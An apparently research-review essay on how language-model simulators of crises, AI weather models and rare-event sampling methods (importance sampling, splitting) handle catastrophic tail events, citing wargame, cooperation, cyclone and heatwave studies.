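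For 16 of the 21 actions, how often GPT-3.5 chose the action did not differ significantly from how often the human teams did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not closer to the human teams. The models were not always more aggressive than people. In the first move, all three were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets.

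The models were poor at playing different kinds of people. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. Simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players had to debate their way to an agreement did not help.

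This kind of uniformity matters for tail events because they may depend on unusual leaders. Suppose one rival leader in ten is reckless and turns 10% of crises into catastrophes, while the others never do, so the overall rate is 1%. A simulator that gives every rival the personality of a typical leader would never produce a catastrophe. One that gives every rival the average risk would produce the right overall rate, but an adviser trained on its rollouts could not warn ministers that the reckless leader was ten times as dangerous as average.

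In a more recent study of customer service, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers, who needed help with an airline booking or a shop order. The same AI agent, based on GPT-5.2, served them all across 165 tasks.

The simulated customers were more uniform and cooperative than the human ones. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and to react calmly when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

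More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and neither were four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their findings brought some features closer to human behaviour, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A developer who tested a border plan only against rivals like these would overestimate its chance of success. But a person returning shoes behaves very differently from a hostile government, and the models that led governments in Payne's games never made a concession. Language models can be too agreeable in one role and too aggressive in another, so a correction based on one role could make the model's behavior in the other worse.

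### How cooperation changes with training

Simple games make it easier to compare many models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. The models performed similarly to one another at coordinating with a partner and reasoning several steps ahead, but their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people in one-shot versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

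Cooperation rates also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. If analysts replaced the model behind a border simulator with its successor, the simulated rival could become more or less cooperative even though the real country had not changed.

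Some models with similar overall cooperation rates also behaved differently at the end of a game. In the last of ten rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. Rollouts that stopped before the last round would miss this difference.

Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each company trains its models. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and design, and the companies don't publish enough detail to rule out other causes.

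*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing the same model at three stages of training: after pretraining on general text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The study covered seven families of small open models, giving 21 models in all. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven games.

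In one game, each player either keeps a unit of money or pays it into a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. The table shows how often players paid into the pool when they could see the last 40 rounds. The return is what each player receives for each unit paid into the pool.

| Training stage | Return of 0.8 | Return of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 60% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 43% | 34% |
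| Trained on preferences or rewards | 42% | 31% |

Models from later training stages cooperated less and responded more to changes in the return. Halving the return barely affected the pretrained models, so some of their apparent generosity may have been insensitivity to the payoffs.

The models also cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. When the visible record grew from 2 rounds to 40, average cooperation across six of the games fell by about 1 percentage point for the pretrained models, 8 points for the fine-tuned models and 11 points for the models from the final training stage, so most of this drop was present after fine-tuning. In the seventh game, however, where players choose how much money to claim, models from later stages made higher claims, which is the more cooperative choice.

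Later training doesn't always make a model more hostile. According to Elbaum and Panter, the most escalatory model in the wargame by Rivera and colleagues was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. Payne suspects that such training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines, although outsiders can't check this. The same kind of training could plausibly delay a model's use of force while also making it stop sharing sooner.

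### Fewer moves after training on games

Training on games can also reduce the variety of a model's moves. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on four versions of tic-tac-toe. A computer can solve these games completely, so the researchers knew every best move in every position. One training set gave a single best move per position, and another gave all the best moves.

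A model inevitably loses some variety when it stops making bad moves, so Sha and colleagues compared each model's variety with the most variety possible at its level of accuracy. Training on single moves reduced variety more than necessary, often early in training, before the model had become accurate. When the model also learned to write out its reasoning, it almost always chose the same move in a given position, even when several were equally good. Training on all the best moves preserved more variety and, with written reasoning, was about as accurate as training on single moves for the positions used in training.

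In a crisis, this narrowing would harm forecasts and advice. An archive records one move per crisis, so a model could learn to predict that move with near certainty even though the rival might easily have chosen another. In the earlier game of the two passes, an adviser trained on only one of the equally good answers would always guard the same pass, and the attacker would take the other. Training on both answers equally would not produce the safest mix, which is three to one.

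### When game rules become training data

These studies measure how models play crisis games. None of them trains a decision-support model on the games and then tests what it has learned, and no other published study appears to have done so. If a model were trained on such games, their objectives, menus of actions and accident rules could become part of its prior assumptions about strategy.

The training objective would matter most if analysts rewarded winning. An adviser trained this way on Payne's games would learn that escalation gains territory and restraint loses it. In the next generation, a more aggressive adviser would play both sides, making restraint even less successful. The game records would then seem to confirm that the world is dangerous, even though this pattern came from rewarding wins.

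The options offered in a simulation limit what an adviser trained on its records can learn to recommend. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original question offered only cooperation or refusal, so records of the answers would contain no such proposals. Records would also lack examples of any option that was offered but never chosen. None of the 650 choices in Payne's study was a concession, so an adviser that estimated probabilities by counting them would estimate a zero chance of a government making one.

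The training data could record accidents in Payne's games as if they reflected human intentions, because the opponent sees only the final action and a training record might contain no more than that. Several footnotes in Payne's own paper contain this mistake, describing GPT-5.2 as choosing strategic nuclear war in games where the main text explains that an accident caused it. Even if analysts labelled every accident correctly, the adviser would still learn the games' accident rate of 5% to 15%. Payne included accidents to see how models handle them and does not present the rate as an estimate of the real risk.

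Adding simulated crises could greatly raise or lower the border adviser's estimate of catastrophe. The archive holds 200 real crises, two of which were catastrophes, matching the true rate of 1%. If analysts add 200 simulated crises in which strategic nuclear war occurs as often as in Payne's games, three times in 21, the combined rate is 7.6%. Without the two wars caused by accidents, it would be 2.9%. If the simulations instead contain no wars, as in League and Dawson's first two versions, the combined rate is 0.5%, the point at which the precaution stops being worthwhile.

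### An experiment to test the effect

Researchers could test this with one open model and a set of new border crises. Before any training, the model would play each crisis under every combination of three rules: an assigned objective or none, menu or free-form moves, and accidents or no accidents. Comparing these games would show which of the differences between Payne's games and League and Dawson's affect escalation.

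The researchers would then train a separate copy of the model on the games from each combination, using the same number of crises and training steps. They would train one more copy on games with shuffled endings, to separate the effect of training on crises from the effect of training on their outcomes. Each copy would generate the next set of games under its own rules, and this would repeat for several generations. A parallel set of runs would add human-played games in every generation.

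All the copies would then take the same test, with crises and rules that were new to all of them. The researchers would record how often each copy's crises ended in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe it had stated beforehand, how varied its moves were and whether a description of the rival leader changed its play. If the copies trained with accidents started more wars in a test without accidents, they would have carried the accident rule over as a prior. If every copy still played like the original model, the rules would matter less than the model's earlier training. The researchers could test the role of text directly by training other copies on writing about either threats or restraint, without changing the rules.

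The test would need many more games than the existing studies. The researchers would need roughly 2,300 crises for each copy to have an 80% chance of telling a catastrophe rate of 1% from one of 2%. Only models could play that many. Lamparth and colleagues' 48 human teams would be enough to check how often people make common moves, but too few to measure a 1% rate of catastrophe.

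## The record of AI weather forecasts on extreme events

AI weather models forecast by rollout, using each prediction as input for the next. A typical model predicts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Ten days later, forecasters can check the whole forecast against the actual weather, including heatwaves and storms, whereas a border simulator's predictions can never be checked this way.

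Developers have also trained some of these models on their own rollouts. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) did this. The model first learned to predict a single six-hour step, then two steps, starting the second from its own first prediction. ECMWF then lengthened the rollouts by six hours at a time until they covered three days.

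This resembles the border loop, but the training target is different. At every step, training compares the rollout with a record of the weather that followed, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The forecasting model's output is used only as input to the next step, so training can teach it to limit compounding error. If such a model underestimates extremes, the cause is not that it learned from its own outcomes.

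### Why squared error favours the average future

Developers trained many of the early AI weather models to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm three days away has a 10% chance of striking a town with winds of 50 metres per second, and otherwise passes by and leaves winds of 10. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average,

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 metres per second.

A forecast of 14 m/s matches neither possible outcome and is well below hurricane force, which starts at about 33 m/s. Six hours before the storm arrives, the chance of a strike might be 95%, and the best forecast under squared error would be 48 m/s. Training on squared error therefore does little harm when the model predicts one short step. When training extends over several days, the model learns to smooth away whatever it cannot predict that far ahead, which weakens the extremes in its forecasts.

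A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible future instead of an average. If such runs produced a strike 10% of the time, the expected squared error of a single run would be 288, twice the 144 of the average forecast. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result from 1974 that the typical error of a perfect single forecast levels off at √2 times that of the average of a perfect ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same moment. A developer can therefore get a lower error than a single run of even a perfect simulation by blurring the forecast.

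### Longer training rollouts and narrower ensembles

Brenowitz and colleagues tested the effect of multi-step training directly. They trained a neural network to predict one six-hour step, fine-tuned it on progressively longer rollouts, and compared versions trained on 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps. The longest rollouts covered nearly three days.

The network gives only one forecast per starting point, so the researchers built ensembles from nine forecasts of the same moment, started 12 hours apart. Some of these began later than the nominal starting time, so the method is useful only for studying past weather. The test period was January to October 2018.

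Each extension of the training rollouts reduced the error of single air temperature forecasts, and the total reduction was considerable. The error of the ensemble average fell much less, because its members became more alike. In ensembles built the same way from ECMWF's physics-based model, the spread roughly matched the error, but the network's spread fell further below its error as the training rollouts grew. Brenowitz and colleagues did not measure extremes in this test, but as in the earlier Gaussian example, even a slight narrowing of the ensemble would make forecasts of extremes much less likely.

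The same problem affected comparisons between well-known models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which was trained on rollouts of up to three days, made better single forecasts than Huawei's Pangu-Weather. But when Brenowitz and colleagues built an ensemble from each model, the ensembles performed almost equally well. Google DeepMind dropped multi-step training in GraphCast's successor, GenCast, which generates a range of possible forecasts instead of one average.

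Multi-step training narrowed the network's ensembles, and so did giving it a coarser internal grid. But the training objective matters a great deal. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that changed only GraphCast's loss function. After the change, the model could resolve features as small as 160 km, down from 1,250 km.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

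A better training objective can't supply events that the data lack. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing storms from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 used to train the AI model FourCastNet. One version of the model used all the data, and another excluded every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. A control version lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms.

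The researchers then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which pressure fell below 970 hPa. The full and control versions predicted the strengthening fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started that version from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

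The three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms, so a forecaster could not have detected the problem from those results. Similarly, a border simulator trained on an archive without major wars could predict minor clashes well but forecast every developing war as another minor clash.

Training on events from other regions helped when those events were similar. Sun and colleagues trained other versions of the model with strong storms removed from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did predict that storms in that basin would strengthen, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Deep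 low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which remained in all the training sets, did not help in the same way, probably because different physical processes drive them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines learning from other regions in the case of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024.

This is a reason to add wars between other countries to the border adviser's archive, though it is much harder to tell which wars have similar causes than which storms do.

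### Record-breaking weather and false alarms

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, April 2026) compares forecasts from around the world of weather that broke local heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017. According to the summary in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi predicted too few records and made them too mild, compared with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based run, HRES. The errors grew when records were broken by wider margins, which Zhang and Fischer's team took as evidence that AI models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented weather.

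Several groups replied in October. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison is between an average and a single run of a physical model. An AI model trained on squared error would forecast 14 for the storm in the example even if it had learned the probabilities perfectly, while HRES would sometimes forecast 50. HRES forecasts of record heat were also above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases, but that does not make the single run a better forecasting system than the ensemble.

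The other objection is that scoring forecasts only when a record fell ignores false alarms. In the storm example, a forecaster who always predicts 50 has no error on the days when the storm strikes.

This selection also explains why errors can grow with the size of the extreme. Suppose two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance move a day's temperature away from normal, and forecasters can predict only one of them. The best possible forecast of the mean will then be 2 degrees too low, on average, on days that turn out 4 degrees above normal, and 4 degrees too low on days that turn out 8 degrees above. Garg and colleagues derive a bias that grows linearly in this way, say that all data-driven models have it, and find a similar pattern in tests of ten AI models. But a perfect forecast of the mean would also have a linear bias, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a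 model can't extrapolate.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted the false alarms. Zhongwei Zhang also led the disputed study. The paper's rates imply the following results for every 100 heat records broken in 2022, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead combined.

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
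|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES scored best when Biegert and colleagues assessed only the observed records. It scored worst at longer lead times on a measure that includes false alarms, but that measure penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. In a further analysis that separated the information in the forecasts from their miscalibration, all four models contained roughly the same information about records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) is more favourable to AI and finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings.

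The best model therefore depends on the decision. If a precaution costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 1,000, a government that acts on every forecast record would do better with HRES, because a missed record costs far more than a false alarm. If the precaution costs 600 units, the government would do better with Aurora. A probability forecast would be better still, because it would let each user decide when to act.

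### Scoring a whole distribution

Newer AI models produce ensembles, and researchers usually score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most *z*, and *y* is the actual result, then

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*}]² d*z* = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|.

The term 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if the result was at most *z* and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold. In the second form, *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better, and the score falls when the draws are close to the result and, because of the last term, when they differ from each other. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule.

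The threshold-weighted version includes only the part of the integral above a chosen level *t*, which is the same as raising every forecast value and result below *t* to *t* before scoring. It concentrates on extremes but still counts false alarms, because a forecast that puts probability above *t* is penalized when the result is below *t*. It remains proper as long as researchers choose *t* without looking at the outcome.

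The table below gives the expected scores for the storm with a 10% chance of striking. The last row gives the true probabilities, and its squared errors are for one random draw from them.

| Forecast wind | Squared error | Squared error when the storm strikes | CRPS | CRPS above 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 144 | 1,296 | 7.2 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 | 4.0 | 1.70 |
| 50 | 1,440 | 0 | 36.0 | 15.30 |
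| 10% chance of 50, 90% chance of 10 | 288 | 1,440 | 3.6 | 1.53 |

Only the two CRPS columns put the true probabilities first. Squared error favours the average, and scoring only the strikes favours permanent alarm.

Like the Brier score, the CRPS still penalizes errors in small probabilities only lightly. A forecast that rules out the strike scores only 11% worse than one that gives its true probability. If the chance of a strike were 1%, ruling it out would score 1% worse, with or without the threshold. Training on the CRPS no longer rewards a model for forecasting the average, but it only weakly rewards estimating a 1% risk accurately.

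### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues used these scores to compare ensembles of temperature forecasts over land. The AI models were Google's WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS, and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. They were compared with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The researchers counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour.

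| Ensemble | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | 1.48 | 39–45% | – |
| ECMWF, corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | about 0.95 | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% | 24% |

The ratios and Brier scores are for forecasts three days ahead, and the ranges in the middle column cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. For every 100 records that the raw ECMWF ensemble's probabilities implied, 148 occurred, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2. The conditional severity of WeatherNext 2's forecasts was also well calibrated by Allen and colleagues' definition of tail calibration. The middle column counts only observed records, so it again favours forecasts that exaggerate. The corrected ensemble does well there partly because it predicts too many records.

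A ratio near 1 means the totals agree, but forecasts that are too high in one region can cancel out forecasts that are too low in another. The Brier scores are evidence that the AI ensembles were also better at predicting when and where records would be broken.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles for the same year on a coarser grid. All four scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken. When a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than ECMWF's. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but a minister might have wrongly taken the better score to mean better warnings of record heat.

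For heat far beyond the old record, ECMWF's ensemble implied 8.3 times as many cases as occurred. WeatherNext 2 implied about two-thirds as many, and two of the other AI ensembles implied more than twice as many. These ratios are uncertain because only 28 such cases occurred, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave.

The physics-based ensemble therefore predicted too few heat records in one study and far too many extreme ones in the other. The studies used different thresholds, grids and estimates of the actual weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly took the actual weather from ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues took it from the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting states, but only 317,268 were in both.

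Disagreement between reference datasets can change which model scores best. When Wessel and colleagues switched the reference to ERA5, ECMWF's raw ensemble had better Brier scores than either AI model for records three days ahead. When they checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again scored better than ECMWF's ensemble, WeatherNext 2 by 10% and WeatherGen by 7%. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. The station results make the overall finding more credible, but the ratio of 0.97 depends on the choice of reference data.

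### Tropical cyclones: better paths, weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. Its main score measured how much probability an ensemble gave to the storm's actual position. Among the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% and the operational GenCast did so on 78%. Among 106 storms from 2021–2023, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble on 68%.

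Both AI models did worse on peak winds, making them too weak at short and intermediate lead times in 2025, while ECMWF's average error stayed within 10%. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors. Their winds resembled those in ERA5, which underestimates cyclones, even though developers had later fine-tuned both models on ECMWF data with stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training data still influenced the models, though they did not test this by retraining. If the same happened with a border adviser, some of the bias from simulated crises could survive later training on real ones.

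The study includes only storms that formed, so it doesn't penalize ensembles for predicting cyclones that never appeared. Its results also don't extend to every AI ensemble. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm paths better than the AI ensembles tested.

Better training targets seem to fix much of the wind problem. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather data and expert records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. WeatherNext Cyclones also predicted peak winds more accurately than a specialised American model with much finer resolution. The cyclone records total about 10 megabytes and the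 weather data 20 terabytes, so a small amount of accurate data about extremes had a large effect.

The model can also produce 1,000 forecasts at a time. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the model has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in an ensemble of 1,000, compared with 5% in an ensemble of 50. Rare-event sampling can find such outcomes with fewer runs.

### What the new objective repaired

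The newer models most likely keep more of their extremes because their training no longer favours the average. Long rollouts were not harmful in themselves. Alet and colleagues trained on rollouts of up to three days, about as long as those that narrowed the ensembles in Brenowitz and colleagues' test, but used the CRPS instead of squared error. They report the best-calibrated forecasts of cyclone intensity so far. However, the two teams used different models and data, and neither trained the same network on the same rollouts with each score. GenCast achieved similar improvements with a different method, so the CRPS is not the only remedy.

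Forecasts with a good CRPS can also contain errors that the score doesn't reveal. Lang and colleagues found that their CRPS-trained model added too much small-scale variation to its forecasts, the opposite of blurring. Scoring large and small scales separately during training reduced the excess but barely changed the standard forecast scores.

The evidence on record heat covers one year, and temperature is easier to test than most hazards because it varies smoothly and produces many cases. Results for wind were mixed. For winds far above the previous record, WeatherNext 2's ten-day forecasts implied more than five times as many cases as occurred, and their Brier score was 21% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented rainfall or cyclones, and say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

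The heat results are also compatible with the failure that Sun and colleagues found. A temperature that breaks the record in London can be ordinary in Madrid, so a global model's training data may include many similar conditions. The FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones had no comparable examples from any region. A border crisis could be unprecedented for one border or unprecedented anywhere, and good forecasts of the first kind would be little evidence that a model could forecast the second.

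## Methods that aim directly at rare catastrophic outcomes

Suppose that in the border simulator, one kind of crisis has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The simplest way to estimate that chance is to run *N* rollouts and count the catastrophes. If the simulator's true rate is *p*, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

√((1 − *p*) / (*Np*)).

Estimating the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million independent rollouts. For a 1-in-100,000 event it takes about ten million, as *SCARCE* (2026) points out for tests of AI systems. With that many rollouts, the estimate is still off by more than 10% about a third of the time. Reducing the chance of such an error to 5% takes almost four million rollouts for the 1-in-10,000 event, or 20 million by the more cautious formula in *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026),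 which assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed.

If none of the *N* rollouts ends in catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the catastrophe rate is about 3/*N*, so 10,000 rollouts without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000.

More rollouts narrow these margins, but they still can't correct a simulator whose rate is wrong.

### Sampling disasters on purpose

Importance sampling makes catastrophes common and then corrects for having done so. Analysts draw each rollout *x* from an altered distribution *q* instead of the simulator's own distribution *p*. In the standard estimator, which *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) sets out, each catastrophe counts with a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

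estimate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all rollouts that end in catastrophe.

Suppose a catastrophe requires the rival to mobilise, which has a 1% chance, and then a local commander to open fire, which has a 1% chance once the rival has mobilised. The analysts raise both chances to 50% in the simulation. A quarter of the rollouts now end in catastrophe, and each of these gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004. With about 75 catastrophes in 300 rollouts, the estimate is 75 × 0.0004/300, or 0.0001, which is the true probability. The standard error is 10% of the estimate. Plain counting would need a million rollouts to be as precise.

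The method works this well only because the analysts knew how catastrophes happen. Suppose a catastrophe can also start with a surprise attack without mobilisation, which has its own 1 in 10,000 chance, so the true rate is 2 in 10,000. The altered simulator produces a surprise attack in only 1 of 20,000 rollouts, so 300 rollouts almost certainly include none. The estimate stays at 1 in 10,000, and its apparent standard error is still 10%. If a surprise attack does occur, its weight is 1.98 and the estimate jumps to 0.67%, more than 30 times too high. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) gives the formal requirement that *q* must be able to produce every rare event that *p* can. This example meets that requirement and the estimate is right on average, but no single study would come close to the true rate.

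Importance sampling can also measure how often a language model produces harmful output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate of harm as 10,000 ordinary ones for most prompts in a safety benchmark. These estimates only need to be accurate about the model itself. When a model simulates a foreign government, an accurate estimate of the model's behavior may still be wrong about the government's.

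Searching for the safest plan makes sampling harder, because plans fail in different ways and a *q* that suits one may suit another badly. Analysts can update *q* as the search goes on, but Lam and Meesena show that this may not be enough. In their example, a standard optimisation algorithm looks for an extreme percentile of a normal distribution. When it started on the risky side, it almost always failed whatever the step size, because small steps barely moved it and large ones overshot the target by a long way. From the safe side, it converged with a well-chosen step size. Without importance sampling, it needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to stay equally stable. For the border adviser, this suggests starting from an overly cautious plan and relaxing it.

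### Training on disasters without their weights

Analysts may be tempted to train the next model on oversampled rollouts because they contain so many catastrophes. But if the analysts drop the weights that correct for oversampling, the model learns that 25% of these crises end in catastrophe, when the true figure is 1 in 10,000. This version of the loop overestimates the risk, and oversampling again increases the error. Raising a 1% chance to 50% multiplies its odds by 99. The new model already gives mobilisation and gunfire a 50% chance each, so the same multiplier raises each to 99%, and 98% of the next batch ends in catastrophe.

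Keeping the weights in the training loss prevents this. Each catastrophe then has very little weight, the correct probability again has the lowest expected loss, and the model can still learn from many examples of how catastrophes unfold. The analysts could instead use the weights to choose which rollouts to train on, but a training set of 1,000 rollouts chosen that way would have a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe.

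He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, built a loop of this kind for robots. A small network, trained on a robot's attempts, scores how risky each situation is. The system then collects training data mainly from high-scoring situations and resamples it in proportion to *p*/*q* to roughly restore the situations' original frequencies. A new policy learns from this data. In use, the system switches between the new policy and the original one based on a risk threshold. The combined systems reduced failure rates by 59–67% in walking and handling tasks, and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow language instructions.

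These are good results for robots, but they don't provide probabilities. He and colleagues say that their scores rank risks but are not calibrated, and that resampling can't bring back situations the system never selected. Concentrating on unusual cases can also reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. In a small classification test, the researchers gave a network more kinds of unusual cases and fewer kinds of ordinary ones. Accuracy on the unusual kinds missing from the original training set rose from 45% to 77%, while accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92% to 71%.

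The basis for selection also matters. Keeping extra crises because they ended in war changes how often a tense opening leads to war in the data, while collecting extra crises with tense openings does not.

### Splitting promising rollouts

Splitting does not change the simulator's probabilities. The analysts define stages on the way to catastrophe, save the rollouts that reach each stage, and start many new rollouts from there. They then estimate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the chances of passing from each stage to the next. Four stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the errors at each stage are independent, 3,600 attempts per stage, or 14,400 in total, give a standard error of about 10% of the estimate. Direct simulation would need about a million attempts for the same precision.

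*Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often strong tropical cyclones form in an AI weather model. The study started from 98 atmospheric states from the 2022 Atlantic season and followed disturbances as their central pressure fell from 1,000 to 975 hectopascals (hPa) in four stages. In the conditions a day before Hurricane Earl formed, disturbances reached 1,000 hPa about 0.084 times a day. Their chances of completing each stage in turn were 26%, 68%, 60% and 36%, which gives 0.0031 cyclones a day.

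Direct counting in the same model gave 0.0036. Across all 98 states, the ratio of the two estimates averaged 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Splitting was 3 times as efficient as direct counting in the most active conditions and 140 times in the quietest, with a geometric mean of 14. Schreck and colleagues say this agreement confirms their arithmetic but does not show that cyclones form equally often in the real atmosphere.

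Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, studied week-long heatwaves in PlaSim, a physics-based climate model simple enough to run 50,000 times as a reference. Their method runs 400 PlaSim simulations of a summer month in parallel. Every five days in the second half of the month, an AI emulator of PlaSim forecasts how hot each simulation will become. The method duplicates simulations with hotter forecasts, ends others, and adjusts the weights so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimated probability of a heatwave.

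The estimates matched the reference for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while plain counting with 400 simulations was accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years heatwave, the method was more than 100 times as efficient by most measures. Precision improved less for France, by at most 25-fold and by about tenfold for the rarest events.

Lancelin and colleagues also ran the emulator by itself 50,000 times, and its heatwave frequencies were wrong even for events that happen every decade or so. It still worked as a guide for the PlaSim simulations, because PlaSim supplied the probabilities and a mediocre guide mostly wastes computation. A bad enough guide can lead to wrong conclusions, though. The usual guide, which favours simulations that are already hot, found almost no heatwaves rarer than once in 100 years, which wrongly suggested a limit on how severe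 heatwaves can be.

This suggests a safer use for a border adviser that has learned from its own rollouts. It could steer a separate simulator towards dangerous positions, and the adviser's errors would not enter the estimate directly. The estimate would still be only as good as the simulator. Lancelin and colleagues likewise leave open how well PlaSim's extremes match real ones.

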